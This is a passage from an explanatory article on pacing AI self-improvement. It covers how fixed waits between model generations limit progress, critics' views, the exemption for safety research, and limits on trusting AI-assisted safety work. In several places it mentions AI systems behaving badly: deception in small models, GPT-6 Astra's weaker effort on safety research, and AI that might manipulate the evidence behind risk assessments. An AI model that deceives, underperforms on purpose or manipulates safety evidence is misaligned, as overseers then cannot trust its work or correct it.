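These are medians of very wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

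A fixed wait also slows progress more as generations get shorter. In the earlier example, 14 days is about 8% of a generation at the original pace, 15% at twice the pace and 31% at four times the pace. If each model must help build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four. The limit is less strict in practice because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

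Critics consider 14 days far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, an assumption he calls optimistic. The waits would then add up to 12 weeks at most. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international agreement.

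### Help with defence and safety research

Early AI assistants may also give people more time to prepare, because the skills that speed up AI research can also help with safety and defence. Claude agents have found ways to reduce measurable faults, such as deception, in small models. An AI that finds security flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers find them. While AI is below human level, people can also check more of its work than they could with a stronger system.

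Anthropic's waiting period favours this kind of help because it exempts alignment, security and safety work. Safety researchers can use each new model for two weeks before it starts to speed up work on capabilities. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, argue that with the right preparation people might manage the risks of automated AI research while AI improves faster and spreads more widely than today. They still recommend preparing now in case some form of pacing becomes necessary.

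AI has to speed up safety research at least as much as it speeds up capabilities research, or the gap between them will keep growing. GPT-6 Astra's weaker effort on safety research suggests that AI may not do this. The boundary between the two kinds of research is also unclear. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably makes them both safer and more useful for building their successors. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself where the boundary is.

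Safety work becomes harder to trust as AI does more of it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that they could manipulate the evidence. People would then need independent ways to check the evidence, and checking would take up some of the time the AI saved.

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up their work. If Lifland is right, the few weeks or months gained by current measures will not be enough, however well safety researchers use them.
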